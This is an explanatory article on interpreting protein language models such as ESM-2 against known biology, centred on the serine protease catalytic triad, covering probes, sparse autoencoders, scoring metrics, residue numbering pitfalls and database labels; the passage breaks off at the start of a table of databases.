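# Known protein biology as ground truth for interpreting protein language models

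## Proteins, protein language models and the use of known answers

Protein language models are neural networks that learn to predict amino acids in a protein sequence from the rest of the sequence. Biologists use them to predict protein shapes, estimate the effects of mutations and design new proteins. The training data do not describe what any protein does, yet the models' internal states contain a good deal of information about structure and function. Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn, how they represent it and how they compute their outputs. Proteins suit this research because biochemists have established by experiment, independently of the models, what particular amino acids do in many proteins. One of the best-understood cases is the catalytic triad of the serine proteases, three amino acids that together cut other proteins.

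### Residues, folds and active sites

A protein is a chain of amino acids. The twenty standard kinds of amino acid differ in the size, charge and reactivity of their side chains. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue and identify it by kind and position, as in "serine 40". Many proteins are a few hundred residues long. In the cell, the chain usually collapses into a compact three-dimensional shape, called its fold, which depends largely on its amino acid sequence.

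Folding brings together residues that are far apart in the chain. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, works at a small region called the active site. Several residues there hold the target molecule in place, and a few, the catalytic residues, take part in the reaction. In a serine protease, these are usually a serine, a histidine and an aspartate, which sit side by side in the folded protein despite being dozens of positions apart in the sequence. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, relied on this fact in a study of ESMFold, a network that predicts protein structures. They found that an internal unit labelled "active sites or termini" fed into a unit for contacts between distant residues, and judged the link biochemically sensible because distant residues must come together to form a catalytic site.

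Two proteins are homologous if they descend from a common ancestor, and homologous proteins tend to share a fold and often a function. Residues that matter for the function change least over evolutionary time, which is called conservation. Database curators use homology to copy annotations (recorded facts about a residue, a stretch of residues or a whole protein) from a well-studied protein to its relatives. Homology also makes testing harder, because a hundred related proteases are not a hundred independent tests. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, therefore grouped their sequences at 30% identity and drew at most one protein from each group, which kept large families from dominating the sample of 50,000.

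### Learning from hidden residues

ESM-2 is the protein language model that interpretability researchers have studied most. It is a family of networks with 8 million to 15 billion parameters, trained on about 43 million clusters of similar sequences, or roughly 65 million distinct sequences, according to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*. Training hides about 15% of the residues in a sequence, and the model uses the visible residues on both sides to assign a probability to each possible amino acid at every hidden position. The penalty at a hidden position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true amino acid. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 3.0 if the model gives all twenty amino acids equal probability and about 0.1 if it gives the true one a probability of 0.9.

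Under this objective, a model can learn about functions such as catalysis only from the traces they leave in sequences. A residue that evolution has kept constant across a family is easy to predict from context, and when two positions tend to change together, each helps to predict the other. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that protein language models mainly store such patterns of joint change and have not learned the physics of proteins. Correctly predicting a hidden catalytic serine is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned about catalysis, because it may have relied on the protein's resemblance to thousands of related sequences.

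The model represents each residue as an embedding, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. The smallest ESM-2 has six layers and 320 numbers per residue, so a protein of 250 residues is represented at each layer by a table with 250 rows and 320 columns. ESM-2 is a transformer, like most text models, and each transformer layer updates the embeddings in two steps. In the attention step, each of several attention heads computes, for every residue, a set of weights over all positions in the chain. The weights sum to one, and the head adds information from those positions to the residue's embedding in proportion to the weights. The second step transforms each embedding separately. Only the attention step makes one residue's embedding depend on other residues, so researchers have examined attention for signs that a model relates positions that are distant in the sequence but close in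 the fold.

### Probes, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The numbers in an embedding have no labels, and researchers have developed several ways to interpret them. One is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a known property from the embeddings while the language model stays fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing as one of the prominent methods for analysing language models, but notes that it has limitations. The usual probe is linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A simple probe is safer because, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains, a large probe may learn the task by itself, and a high score would then reflect the probe's own training and be weak evidence about the embeddings.

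Looking at single neurons, the individual numbers that the network computes, seldom works as a substitute for a probe, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 320 dimensions can hold only 320 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If few concepts are active at once, they interfere little with one another. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition remains a hypothesis and that neurons can show mixed responses without it.

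Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption of superposition. Such a network rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For the smallest ESM-2, Simon and Zou used a dictionary of 10,240 features, 32 for each dimension of the embedding. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding the embedding and the total activation of the features, so most features stay at zero for any given residue. Setlur and colleagues found that their features were active on about 1% of the residues in a given protein.

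Neither penalty refers to biology. Onkar Gujral, who led a study of such autoencoders at MIT, said in MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* that "you aren't training it to be interpretable", and that interpretability turns out to follow from sparsity. Whether a particular feature is interpretable still needs checking. The word "feature" can also mislead, because its meaning varies. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. In work on proteins, the word commonly covers any unit of the autoencoder, whatever it responds to and whether or not anyone has tested its effects.

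### Checking against what is known

Researchers typically interpret a feature in a text model by collecting the passages that activate it most and naming what they have in common. Sometimes another language model does the naming. A second reader may prefer a different name, and there is often no outside fact to show which is correct. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, observe that such manual judgements depend on the researcher's knowledge and tend to be inconsistent.

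Board games are one setting where the right answers are known. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small text-style model on transcripts of Othello, a game played with black and white discs on an 8×8 board. The transcripts list only moves, and the model had no information about the rules or the board. The researchers could compute the state of every square from the moves and the rules, and they trained probes that successfully recovered it from the model's activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models and concluded that these too induce the layout of the board. Karvonen and colleagues extended the method to chess and to sparse autoencoders, comparing the activity of a feature with statements such as "there is a knight on f3", which are either true or false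 of a given position.

Simon and Zou draw the parallel with proteins explicitly. If a feature seems to mark catalytic serines, researchers can use crystal structures and mutation experiments to check which serines are catalytic. The parallel is limited because the rules of a game give complete and exact labels, while protein annotations have gaps. These annotations come from laboratory work on a limited number of proteins and from inference to their relatives. Simon and Zou add that interpreting biological features takes specialist knowledge.

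A deeper limit, for games and proteins alike, is that the known answer describes the game or protein rather than how the model works. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) points out that no ground truth exists for a model's actual decision process. A feature that matches the triad is informative because a chance match would be unlikely. Failure to find such a feature is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the information, encode it in a form the method cannot detect, or predict residues well in some other way.

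### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Any comparison with known sites needs a score, and the choice matters more than usual because the sites are rare. For example, a protein might have 250 residues, 3 of them catalytic. A detector, such as a probe or a single feature, gives every residue a number, and the catalytic residues rank 10th, 11th and 12th.

To turn the ranking into picks, one sets a threshold and picks everything above it. Precision is the share of picks that are correct, and recall is the share of catalytic residues that are picked. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

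| Residues picked | Correct picks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Top 12 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| All 250 | 3 | 0.012 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen catalytic residue ranks above a randomly chosen non-catalytic one, with ties counted as half. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, 9 of the 247 non-catalytic residues rank above the catalytic ones and the other 238 rank below, so the AUROC is 238 ÷ 247, or about 0.96. The AUROC is high even though none of the detector's three top-ranked residues is catalytic, because most of the comparisons are with non-catalytic residues that are easy to rule out.

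The same caution applies to published figures. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe for active-site residues on the final layer of the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 and measured an AUROC of 0.978 on proteins held out from training. If that figure held within a single protein like the one above, each catalytic residue would still have five or six non-catalytic residues ranked above it on average. The probe clearly picks up a strong signal, but a chemist deciding which three residues to mutate would need to know its precision.

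Some studies instead report the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which averages precision over the thresholds. Its chance level is roughly the share of positives. For features active on about 1% of residues, Setlur and colleagues put that level near 0.01, so a value of 0.2, which would be poor as an AUROC, would be far above chance. Readers also need to check how a study defines F1. Simon and Zou, for instance, count recall by domain (a region of a protein that forms a unit) and precision by residue.

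### Four claims that a test may support

Reports that a protein language model "has learned" an active site can mean any of four different things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

1. The information is decodable: a probe can recover the annotation from the embeddings of proteins that played no part in the probe's training.
2. One unit carries it: a single neuron, feature or attention head tracks the annotation without help from others.
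3. The unit carries more than a simpler property would explain, such as the kind of amino acid, its conservation or the protein's family.
4. The model uses it: a change to the unit, or to the information wherever it sits, alters the model's predictions in the way that the claimed role implies.

The board-game models show how far claims 1 and 2 can diverge. For each square and piece, Karvonen and colleagues found the feature that best detected that piece on that square, as measured by F1, and averaged these best scores into a measure called coverage. They also measured reconstruction, which is how well the whole board can be predicted jointly from all features that are at least 95% precise for some square and piece. For comparison, they ran the same autoencoders on a network with random weights.

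| Method | Chess, coverage | Othello, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Features, trained model | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Features, random weights | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Linear probes recover nearly every square, so claim 1 holds almost perfectly. The best single features reach only about half that score. Together, however, the precise features rebuild most of the board, which suggests that a typical feature responds to a piece in some positions but not in others. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to information that the autoencoders failed to capture, so a low score on claim 2 may reflect the autoencoder as much as the model. Similarly, a probe might easily find a catalytic triad even though no feature corresponds to it.

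The rarity of catalytic residues is most misleading for claim 3. Suppose that the protein of 250 residues contains 15 serines, one of them catalytic, and that a feature is equally active on all 15. As a detector of the catalytic serine, the feature has an AUROC of 0.97, although it carries no information beyond the kind of amino acid. Its precision of 1 in 15 reveals the problem, as does its AUROC among the serines alone, which is exactly 0.5. Researchers who work with probes handle this problem with control tasks, which a probe can solve only by exploiting the suspected confound. Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to proteins with a control for residue identity. The random-weight network in the table serves a related purpose, since its Othello coverage of 0.27 was reached without any learning by the model.

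None of this shows whether claim 4 is true. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as fundamentally correlational, because a property may be present in a model's activations without affecting its output. It cites an experiment that removed grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from a text model's activations and measured how much worse the model then did at its main task. Properties that probes could decode with high accuracy did not always matter much to that task. Hunklinger and Ferruz make the same point about attention in protein models. A head may pick out the right pairs of residues, but that doesn't guarantee that the model uses them when it generates a sequence.

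Evidence for claim 4 comes from interventions, in which researchers change an internal activation or an input residue and measure the effect on the predictions. They can do this without first establishing claim 2, because a model may depend on information spread over hundreds of units. Intervening on all of them together can reveal that dependence even if no single unit would qualify as a detector of the site.

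## The catalytic triad of serine proteases

Testing any of these four claims requires reliable labels. Labels for the catalytic triad are among the most reliable in biochemistry because chemists, crystallographers and protein engineers identified the same three residues by separate methods. Serine proteases are also plentiful, making up over a third of all known protein-cutting enzymes (Di Cera, 2009, *Serine Proteases*). Humans have 178 serine proteases, and 138 of them belong to one family, which includes the digestive enzymes trypsin and chymotrypsin and several enzymes that clot blood.

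### How the triad cuts a peptide bond

A peptide bond links one residue in a protein chain to the next. It joins a carbon atom, which also carries a double-bonded oxygen, to a nitrogen atom. Water breaks this bond extremely slowly on its own. A serine protease first attacks the carbon with the oxygen of a serine side chain and brings in water only at a later stage. In trypsin, whose catalytic residues are histidine 57, aspartate 102 and serine 195, the reaction runs as follows:

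1. Aspartate 102 forms a hydrogen bond with histidine 57. The bond holds the histidine in the right orientation and makes it more basic, meaning readier to accept a proton.
2. The oxygen of serine 195 attacks the carbon of the peptide bond, and histidine 57 takes the proton that the serine gives up.
3. The carbon now has four neighbours instead of three, and its own oxygen carries a negative charge. This short-lived arrangement is the tetrahedral intermediate. Two N–H groups in the protein's backbone, at glycine 193 and serine 195, steady the charged oxygen with hydrogen bonds. Biochemists call the pocket they form the oxyanion hole.
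4. The intermediate collapses and the peptide bond breaks. Histidine 57 passes its proton to the nitrogen, and one piece of the substrate (the protein being cut) drifts away. The other piece stays attached to the serine.
5. A water molecule enters, gives a proton to histidine 57 and attacks the same carbon. A second tetrahedral intermediate forms in the oxyanion hole and collapses, which releases the second piece and restores the serine.

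The difficult step is removing the proton from serine. *The Nϵ‐Rule for Serine, but Not Cysteine Catalytic Triads* (Czapinska and Bochtler, 2022) gives pKa values, which measure how tightly a group holds its proton, of about 13.6 for serine and 6.4 for histidine in solution. With that gap of 7.2 units, the proton would be on the serine about 16 million times as often as on the histidine. In the enzyme, the proton moves to the histidine only during the reaction, when the serine's approach to the substrate makes its proton easier to remove. Most serines in a protease never meet these conditions. Mature human trypsin-1 has about twenty serines, and only one of them catalyzes the cutting of proteins.

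### Evidence from labelling, crystals and mutants

Chemical labelling supplied the earliest evidence, identifying two of the triad's residues before anyone had seen the enzyme's structure. In the 1950s, biochemists treated trypsin and chymotrypsin with diisopropyl fluorophosphate and found that it attached to one particular serine and inactivated the enzyme. Later reagents resembled a substrate and carried a reactive group into the active site, where it attached to histidine 57.

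Labelling evidence is not conclusive, because a bulky label might stop an enzyme simply by getting in the way. *Substrate Assisted Catalysis* (Wells and Carter, 1993), a patent on altered versions of the bacterial protease subtilisin, notes that most chemical modifications of catalytic residues maintain or increase the size of the side chain.

Crystallographers solved the structure of chymotrypsin in the 1960s, the first protease structure at atomic resolution. It showed the serine and the histidine side by side, with an aspartate buried behind the histidine. Subtilisin has a different fold but contains the same arrangement. Wells and Carter list crystal structures of subtilisin with inhibitors, reaction products and imitations of the tetrahedral intermediate in the active site, so the evidence covers several stages of the reaction. The structures are also reproducible. According to an abstract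 reprinted by Proteopedia, a later refinement at a resolution of 1.8 Å (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) was essentially the same as structures from 1969 and 1972.

The catalytic mechanism consists largely of moving protons, but hydrogen atoms are normally invisible in protein crystals. Rypniewski, von der Osten and colleagues observed the catalytically important hydrogens directly in a 1.05 Å structure of a natural subtilisin variant bound to an inhibitor (*Direct Observation of Catalytic Hydrogen Atoms in a Serine Proteinase*).

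A crystal structure shows where a residue is but not how much it contributes. To measure its contribution, protein engineers change the gene so that the enzyme carries a different amino acid at that position. Carter and Wells (1988), in *Dissecting the catalytic triad of a serine protease*, replaced the three catalytic residues of subtilisin with alanine, singly and in combination. Alanine avoids the weakness of chemical labelling because its very small side chain neither crowds the site nor introduces new charges or hydrogen bonds. They then measured the turnover number, kcat, and the Michaelis constant, KM. kcat is the number of substrate molecules that one enzyme molecule converts per second when it has all the substrate it can use. KM is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme runs at half its top speed, and it often reflects how well the substrate binds.

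The mutations greatly reduced kcat but barely changed KM, so they impaired catalysis rather than substrate binding. The table compares these results with those of three other changes to the active site of subtilisin or trypsin.

| Enzyme | Change | Role of the original residue | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtilisin | Ser221 to Ala | Attacks the peptide bond | 2,000,000-fold in kcat |
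| Subtilisin | His64 to Ala | Takes and returns protons | 2,000,000-fold in kcat |
| Subtilisin | Asp32 to Ala | Orients the histidine | 30,000-fold in kcat |
| Subtilisin | All three to Ala | Whole triad | 2,000,000-fold in kcat |
| Subtilisin | Asp32 to Cys | Orients the histidine | 8-fold or 50-fold in kcat/KM, depending on the substrate |
| Trypsin | Asp102 to Asn | Orients the histidine | 10,000-fold in activity at neutral pH |
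| Subtilisin | Asn155 to Leu | Part of the oxyanion hole | 200- to 300-fold in kcat |

Losing all three residues slows the enzyme no more than losing the serine or the histidine alone. If each residue contributed independently, the effects of the three single losses would multiply to a slowdown of about 10¹⁷, but Carter and Wells estimated that the intact enzyme speeds up the reaction by a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ or somewhat more. They concluded that the residues work synergistically, and each contributes little without the others. *Quantum Mechanical Modeling*, a review of enzyme calculations, notes that the mutant lacking all three residues still cuts its substrate about a thousand times faster than water does, and suggests that the binding pocket and the oxyanion hole are the reason.

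The trypsin result connects mutagenesis with the older labelling experiments. *The catalytic role of the active site aspartic acid in serine proteases* (Craik, Roczniak and colleagues, 1987) reports that the mutant's reactivity towards diisopropyl fluorophosphate, which attacks serine 195, fell by about as much as its activity on a substrate. Its reactivity towards a reagent specific to histidine 57 fell only about fivefold. The histidine was evidently still in place and accessible, and the mutant had lost the serine's unusual reactivity.

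Wells and Carter found that subtilisin was a poor enzyme when alanine replaced the histidine at position 64. It worked better on substrates that had a histidine of their own near the cutting point. They interpreted this to mean that the substrate's histidine does the job of the missing one.

The aspartate's role is the least settled of the three. Through the 1990s and 2000s, biochemists argued over whether catalysis depends on an unusually strong hydrogen bond between the aspartate and the histidine, known as a low-barrier hydrogen bond. *A novel engineered subtilisin BPN' lacking a low barrier hydrogen bond* describes the mutant with cysteine at position 32, whose modest loss of activity suggests that efficient catalysis does not require such a bond. Biochemists agree that the aspartate matters, but the size of its contribution depends on what replaces it and on the substrate. All three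 residues can be confidently labelled as catalytic, but treating them as equal hides a difference of nearly a hundredfold in activity between the alanine mutants.

### Numbering the same three residues

The numbers 57, 102 and 195 come from bovine chymotrypsinogen A, the inactive precursor of chymotrypsin. Since 1970, biochemists have numbered other members of the family by aligning them with this protein, so the catalytic serine is serine 195 in all of them, wherever it falls in the chain. Papers and many structure files follow this convention.

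UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences, instead counts from the first residue of each protein's own sequence, which usually includes segments that the cell removes before the enzyme becomes active. In human trypsin-1, the triad is at positions 63, 107 and 200. The last column of the table shows the residues a researcher would label if they looked up the chymotrypsin numbers in the UniProt sequence.

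| Catalytic residue | Chymotrypsin number | UniProt number in human trypsin-1 | Residue at the chymotrypsin number in UniProt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histidine | 57 | 63 | Tryptophan |
| Aspartate | 102 | 107 | Lysine |
| Serine | 195 | 200 | A different serine |

All three labels would be wrong, and the third error is easy to miss because position 195 does hold a serine. A script that checks whether the labelled residue is a serine would accept it, although this serine is in the binding pocket and takes no part in the reaction. A model might then score badly on this protein even if it had located the catalytic serine.

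Adding a constant does not solve the problem, because the shift is six positions for the histidine and five for the other two residues. The shifts differ because trypsin and chymotrypsin have gained and lost residues at different places since they diverged. In subtilisin, the shift is 107 for all three residues. EMBL-EBI's *Subtilisin*, an entry in a catalogue of enzyme mechanisms, lists them as Asp32, His64 and Ser221 in the crystal structure and as Asp139, His171 and Ser328 in UniProt.

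PROSITE, a Swiss database of protein families and sequence patterns, uses a third numbering scheme in its annotation rule *ProRule PRU00274*. The rule counts from the start of the protease domain, which puts the histidine at 42 and the aspartate at 91. Researchers can avoid most of these errors by taking the labels and the sequence from the same database record and then checking the letters around each labelled residue. They also need to allow for the start marker that ESM-2 adds before the first residue, which can shift every label by one.

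### Sequence patterns around the histidine and the serine

PROSITE's *Serine proteases, trypsin family, signatures and profile* documents the residues to check, giving one pattern for the sequence around the histidine and another for the sequence around the serine. In these patterns, square brackets list the amino acids allowed at a position, and x(2) means any two residues.

- Histidine: `[LIVM]-[ST]-A-[STAG]-H-C`, where H is the catalytic residue. Human trypsin-1 has V-S-A-G-H-C.
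- Serine: `[DNSTAGC]-[GSTAPIMVQH]-x(2)-G-[DE]-S-G-[GS]-[SAPHV]-[LIVMFYWH]-[LIVMFYSTANQH]`, where the S between [DE] and G is the catalytic residue. Human trypsin-1 has D-S-C-Q-G-D-S-G-G-P-V-V.

If all twenty amino acids were equally common, the histidine pattern would turn up by chance about once in two million positions. It misses some members of the family, including the complement proteins C1r and C1s, pig plasminogen and two insect trypsins. The serine pattern misses 18 proteases that lack the first conserved glycine. When PROSITE's curators last updated the entry, in 2002, the histidine pattern also matched 18 sequences outside the family, and the serine pattern matched 8. According to PROSITE, a protein with both patterns has a 100% probability of being a trypsin-family protease. The entry has no pattern for the aspartate, so there is no equally simple check for the third label.

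These patterns are convenient for checking data, but they also show that a few neighbouring letters are enough to identify the catalytic serine in most members of the family. A feature that responds to G-D-S-G-G would look like a detector of catalytic serines on any set of trypsins, even if the model had not related the serine to the histidine or the aspartate.

### Similar chemistry in unrelated folds

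The triad evolved more than once. Di Cera counts at least four distinct folds that hold aspartate, histidine and serine in the same spatial arrangement. Since these folds have no known common ancestor, researchers can use them to tell whether proteins are similar because of common ancestry or shared chemistry.

Trypsin consists of two barrel-shaped halves, with the catalytic histidine and aspartate in the first and the serine in the second. The order of these residues along the chain is histidine, aspartate, serine in trypsin; aspartate, histidine, serine in subtilisin; and serine, aspartate, histidine in the alpha/beta hydrolases, which include many fat-splitting lipases as well as the protease prolyl oligopeptidase. The histidine and aspartate are 45 positions apart in trypsin, by chymotrypsin numbering, and 32 apart in subtilisin, so a model that had only memorised the spacing in trypsins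 could not apply it to subtilisins.

The sequence immediately around the catalytic serine differs less between the groups than their folds do. In alpha/beta hydrolases, the serine sits at a sharp turn called the nucleophile elbow, with small residues two places before and two places after it. Trypsin's G-D-S-G-G and subtilisin's G-T-S-M-A also have small residues in these positions. A feature that responds to the catalytic serine in all three groups may therefore be detecting a serine between small residues. PROSITE has a separate pattern for each triad residue in the subtilisin family, which helps to identify sequence similarities between the groups.

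Three-dimensional proximity does not prove catalysis either. Czapinska and Bochtler searched the public archive of protein structures for a serine or similar residue, a histidine and an acidic or related residue in triad geometry, and found many examples with a purely structural role. A histidine ring has two nitrogen atoms, Nδ and Nε, and either can face the serine. In structural triads, Nδ faces the serine somewhat more often, as the greater stability of that arrangement would predict. In serine proteases, Nε faces the serine almost without exception, and this arrangement evolved independently in at least six groups. Czapinska and Bochtler suggest that evolution favoured it because it eases the transfer of the serine's proton. This difference lies in the orientation of a side chain, a far finer detail than the residue contacts that interpretability studies usually compare with a model's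 attention.

Some serine proteases do not have a Ser-His-Asp triad. Di Cera's survey includes groups that pair the serine with a lysine, and others that use a serine with two histidines. A researcher who assumes a Ser-His-Asp triad whenever a protein's description contains "serine protease" will label some catalytic residues that do not exist.

### Familiar folds with different residues

Some proteins keep the fold of a well-known protease but have different residues in the active site. The table compares the main cases, listing residues in the order they occur in the chain.

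| Protein or group | Fold | Residues at the triad positions | Cuts proteins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trypsin | Chymotrypsin | His, Asp, Ser | Yes |
| Poliovirus 3C protease | Chymotrypsin | His, Glu, Cys | Yes |
| Haptoglobin | Chymotrypsin | Lys, Asp, Ala | No |
| Azurocidin | Chymotrypsin | Ser, Asp, Gly | No |
| Subtilisin | Subtilisin | Asp, His, Ser | Yes |
| Sedolisins | Subtilisin | Glu, Asp, Ser | Yes |

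Poliovirus and related viruses cut up their own long protein chains with 3C proteases, which have a cysteine where trypsin has its serine. Cysteine has a pKa of about 9.1, much closer to histidine's than serine's is, so it gives up its proton more easily and depends less on the third residue. Some viral proteases with this fold use only a histidine and a cysteine for catalysis. Czapinska and Bochtler think evolution probably switched between serine and cysteine here, and note that a single nucleotide change can turn some serine codons into cysteine codons. Testing a supposed detector of catalytic residues on the 3C proteases can show whether it depends on the letter S.

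In sedolisins, a glutamate replaces the histidine as the base. According to the family description at NCBI, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, the serine corresponds to subtilisin's, but the aspartate comes from a different part of the chain and follows the glutamate. Another aspartate contributes to the oxyanion hole. *Structural Catalytic Core in Subtilisin-Like Proteins* (2024) treats the Ser-His-Asp and Ser-Glu-Asp enzymes as two families of one structural type. Glutamate holds protons only weakly, so it can act as the base only in acidic conditions, where sedolisins work. Aligning a sedolisin with subtilisin and copying across the labels for the three catalytic residues would misplace at least the aspartate.

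Haptoglobin and azurocidin are pseudoenzymes, proteins that keep an enzyme's fold but have lost residues needed for catalysis. Haptoglobin, which binds haemoglobin that has escaped from red blood cells, has lysine in place of histidine 57 and alanine in place of serine 195. Azurocidin, an antimicrobial protein of white blood cells, has serine and glycine at the same two positions. Both still have aspartate 102. PROSITE's profile, which describes the whole protease domain, detects haptoglobin and another inactive relative, protein Z, along with the working enzymes. NCBI's alignment of trypsin-like proteins also contains inactive members with substituted triad residues. A curator or program that assigns a catalytic triad by family membership alone will therefore mislabel these proteins.

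Azurocidin also shows why researchers should inspect each position separately. It has a serine at position 57, where trypsin has histidine, and no serine at position 195. A researcher who only counted the expected amino acids might find a serine and an aspartate and wrongly conclude that two-thirds of the triad had survived.

A missing triad residue is strong evidence that a protein is inactive, but not proof. *Exploring the Diversity and Function of Serine Proteases in Toxicofera Reptile Venoms* describes a viper protein with arginine in place of histidine 57 and no enzyme activity, and two more inactive venom proteins with substitutions at positions 57 and 195. Another viper enzyme has the same histidine-to-arginine change but still cuts several substrates. If a test relies on a protein being inactive, the label should come from measuring that protein's activity.

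### What the triad label leaves out

The three residues depend heavily on the rest of the protein for catalysis. In trypsin, the oxyanion hole consists of backbone N–H groups, which nearly every amino acid has, so it is hard to infer this role from a residue's identity. Subtilisin also uses the side chain of asparagine 155. *Site-directed mutagenesis and the role of the oxyanion hole in subtilisin* (Bryan, Pantoliano and colleagues, 1986) reports that replacing this asparagine with leucine, which has a similar shape but cannot donate the hydrogen bond, caused the 200- to 300-fold loss in the table above and left KM unchanged. EMBL-EBI lists the asparagine as a catalytic residue, although it is not part of the triad. A probe that ranked it highly would be biochemically correct but would lose precision if only the triad residues were labelled as positives.

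The triad label also leaves out the specificity pocket, which determines where the enzyme cuts. Trypsin has aspartate 189 at the bottom of this pocket, and its negative charge attracts the positively charged side chains of lysine and arginine. Chymotrypsin has a serine there and prefers large, water-repelling side chains. The two enzymes have identical triads, so the triad label does not distinguish them.

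Di Cera reports that converting trypsin into chymotrypsin requires replacing residue 189 and many residues in loops that never touch the substrate, and even then the result is a poor enzyme. In the opposite direction, chymotrypsin with two changes in the pocket acquired trypsin's preference but cut after lysine 5,000 times more slowly than trypsin. Specificity evidently depends on residues spread over much of the protein, so a short list of labelled positions captures it poorly.

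Even the function of serine 195 depends on nearby residues outside the triad. Threonine has the same reactive group as serine plus one small methyl group, but putting it at position 195 almost destroys trypsin's activity. Also replacing cysteines 42 and 58, which normally form a disulfide bridge close to the active site, raised the threonine mutant's activity more than a millionfold. The resulting enzymes were still 100 to 10,000 times less active than ordinary trypsin. Cysteine 58 is the final C of PROSITE's histidine pattern, so a feature that activates on it may be detecting a residue that matters to the active site but isn't catalytic.

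The label also marks a position in the sequence, whether or not the enzyme is active. Cells make trypsin as an inactive precursor that already contains all three triad residues. Another enzyme activates it by cutting the chain between residues 15 and 16. The new end of the chain then pairs with aspartate 194, which brings the oxyanion hole and the binding site into shape. The UniProt sequence of human trypsin-1 is that of the precursor, including the segment that the cell removes, so a model given the whole record is given the inactive form with its active site labelled. Even after activation, thrombin, a clotting enzyme, shifts between active forms and an inactive one in which part of the chain collapses into the active site.

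## Other labelled sites and the databases that record them

A model that encodes the active sites of serine proteases well may do badly on other proteins, so researchers test protein language models on many kinds of site. Trypsin alone has several. It begins with a signal peptide, a short segment that directs the protein out of the cell. It also binds calcium and has disulfide bonds, each of which links the sulfur atoms of two cysteines.

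### Kinds of label

Glycosylation attaches a sugar chain to a residue, and phosphorylation attaches a phosphate group. A zinc finger is a small fold that holds a zinc ion, usually with cysteines and histidines. A transmembrane segment crosses a cell membrane and is typically about twenty residues long. Secondary structure is the local shape of the protein chain, mainly helices and strands. The counts in the table come from statistics that UniProt (2026) published in November for Swiss-Prot, the part of its database that curators review.

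| Label | Usual evidence | What it marks | What the amino acid alone reveals | Records in Swiss-Prot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic residue | Mutants, chemical labelling, structures | Residue | Much: often His, Asp, Glu, Ser or Cys | 181,831 |
| Disulfide bond | Structures, chemical mapping | Pair | Much: always Cys | 142,656 |
| Metal-binding site | Structures with the metal in place | Residue | Much: mostly His, Cys, Asp or Glu | 1,332,180, including sites for other molecules |
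| Zinc finger | Structures, sequence patterns | Stretch | Some: Cys and His hold the zinc | 31,105 |
| Glycosylation site | Mass spectrometry, sequence patterns | Residue | Much: Asn in the N-linked type | 127,377 |
| Phosphorylation site | Mass spectrometry | Residue | Some: usually Ser, Thr or Tyr | 269,908, including other modifications |
| Signal peptide | Sequencing of the mature protein, prediction | Stretch | Little: its place at the start reveals more | 45,548 |
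| Transmembrane segment | Structures, prediction | Stretch | Some: mostly water-repelling residues | 386,607 |
| Secondary structure | Structures | Stretch | Little | 872,664 helices and strands |
| Residue contact | Structures | Pair | Little | None |
| Domain | Structures, family alignments | Stretch | Little | 222,451 |
| Mutation effect | Activity of the altered protein | Residue and its replacement | Some | 111,836 |

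Amino-acid type alone is a strong predictor of some of these labels. When Liu and colleagues ranked residues by type alone, the AUROC was 0.97 for glycosylation and 0.90 for active sites, but only 0.67 for ligand binding. Even when a label occurs only on one amino acid, predicting it from type can produce many false positives. Cysteines make up 1.38% of the 209 million residues in Swiss-Prot, or about 2.9 million. The recorded disulfide bonds involve at most 285,000 of them, so a detector that marked every cysteine would have a precision of about 0.1.

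N-linked glycosylation requires an asparagine followed two places later by serine or threonine, with anything except proline between them. At Swiss-Prot's amino-acid frequencies, about 11% of asparagines would meet this condition by chance. A detector that checked only the next two letters could therefore rule out nearly nine in ten asparagines without any information about the protein's fold or function.

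Disulfide bonds and contacts each involve two residues, so labelling residues individually loses the information about which ones are paired. Simon and Zou converted Swiss-Prot's annotations to single-residue labels. A feature could then score perfectly on disulfide bonds by marking every bonded cysteine, even if the model did not represent which cysteines were bonded to each other.

Which residue pairs count as contacts also depends on the definition. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), which tested how well ordinary chat models can annotate proteins, asked for pairs whose central carbon atoms lie within 8 Å and that are at least 24 positions apart in the chain. Without a minimum separation, a model could do well by naming close neighbours in the chain, which are near each other in any fold.

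### What the databases contain

The labels come from a few large databases, most of which exchange data.

| Database | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
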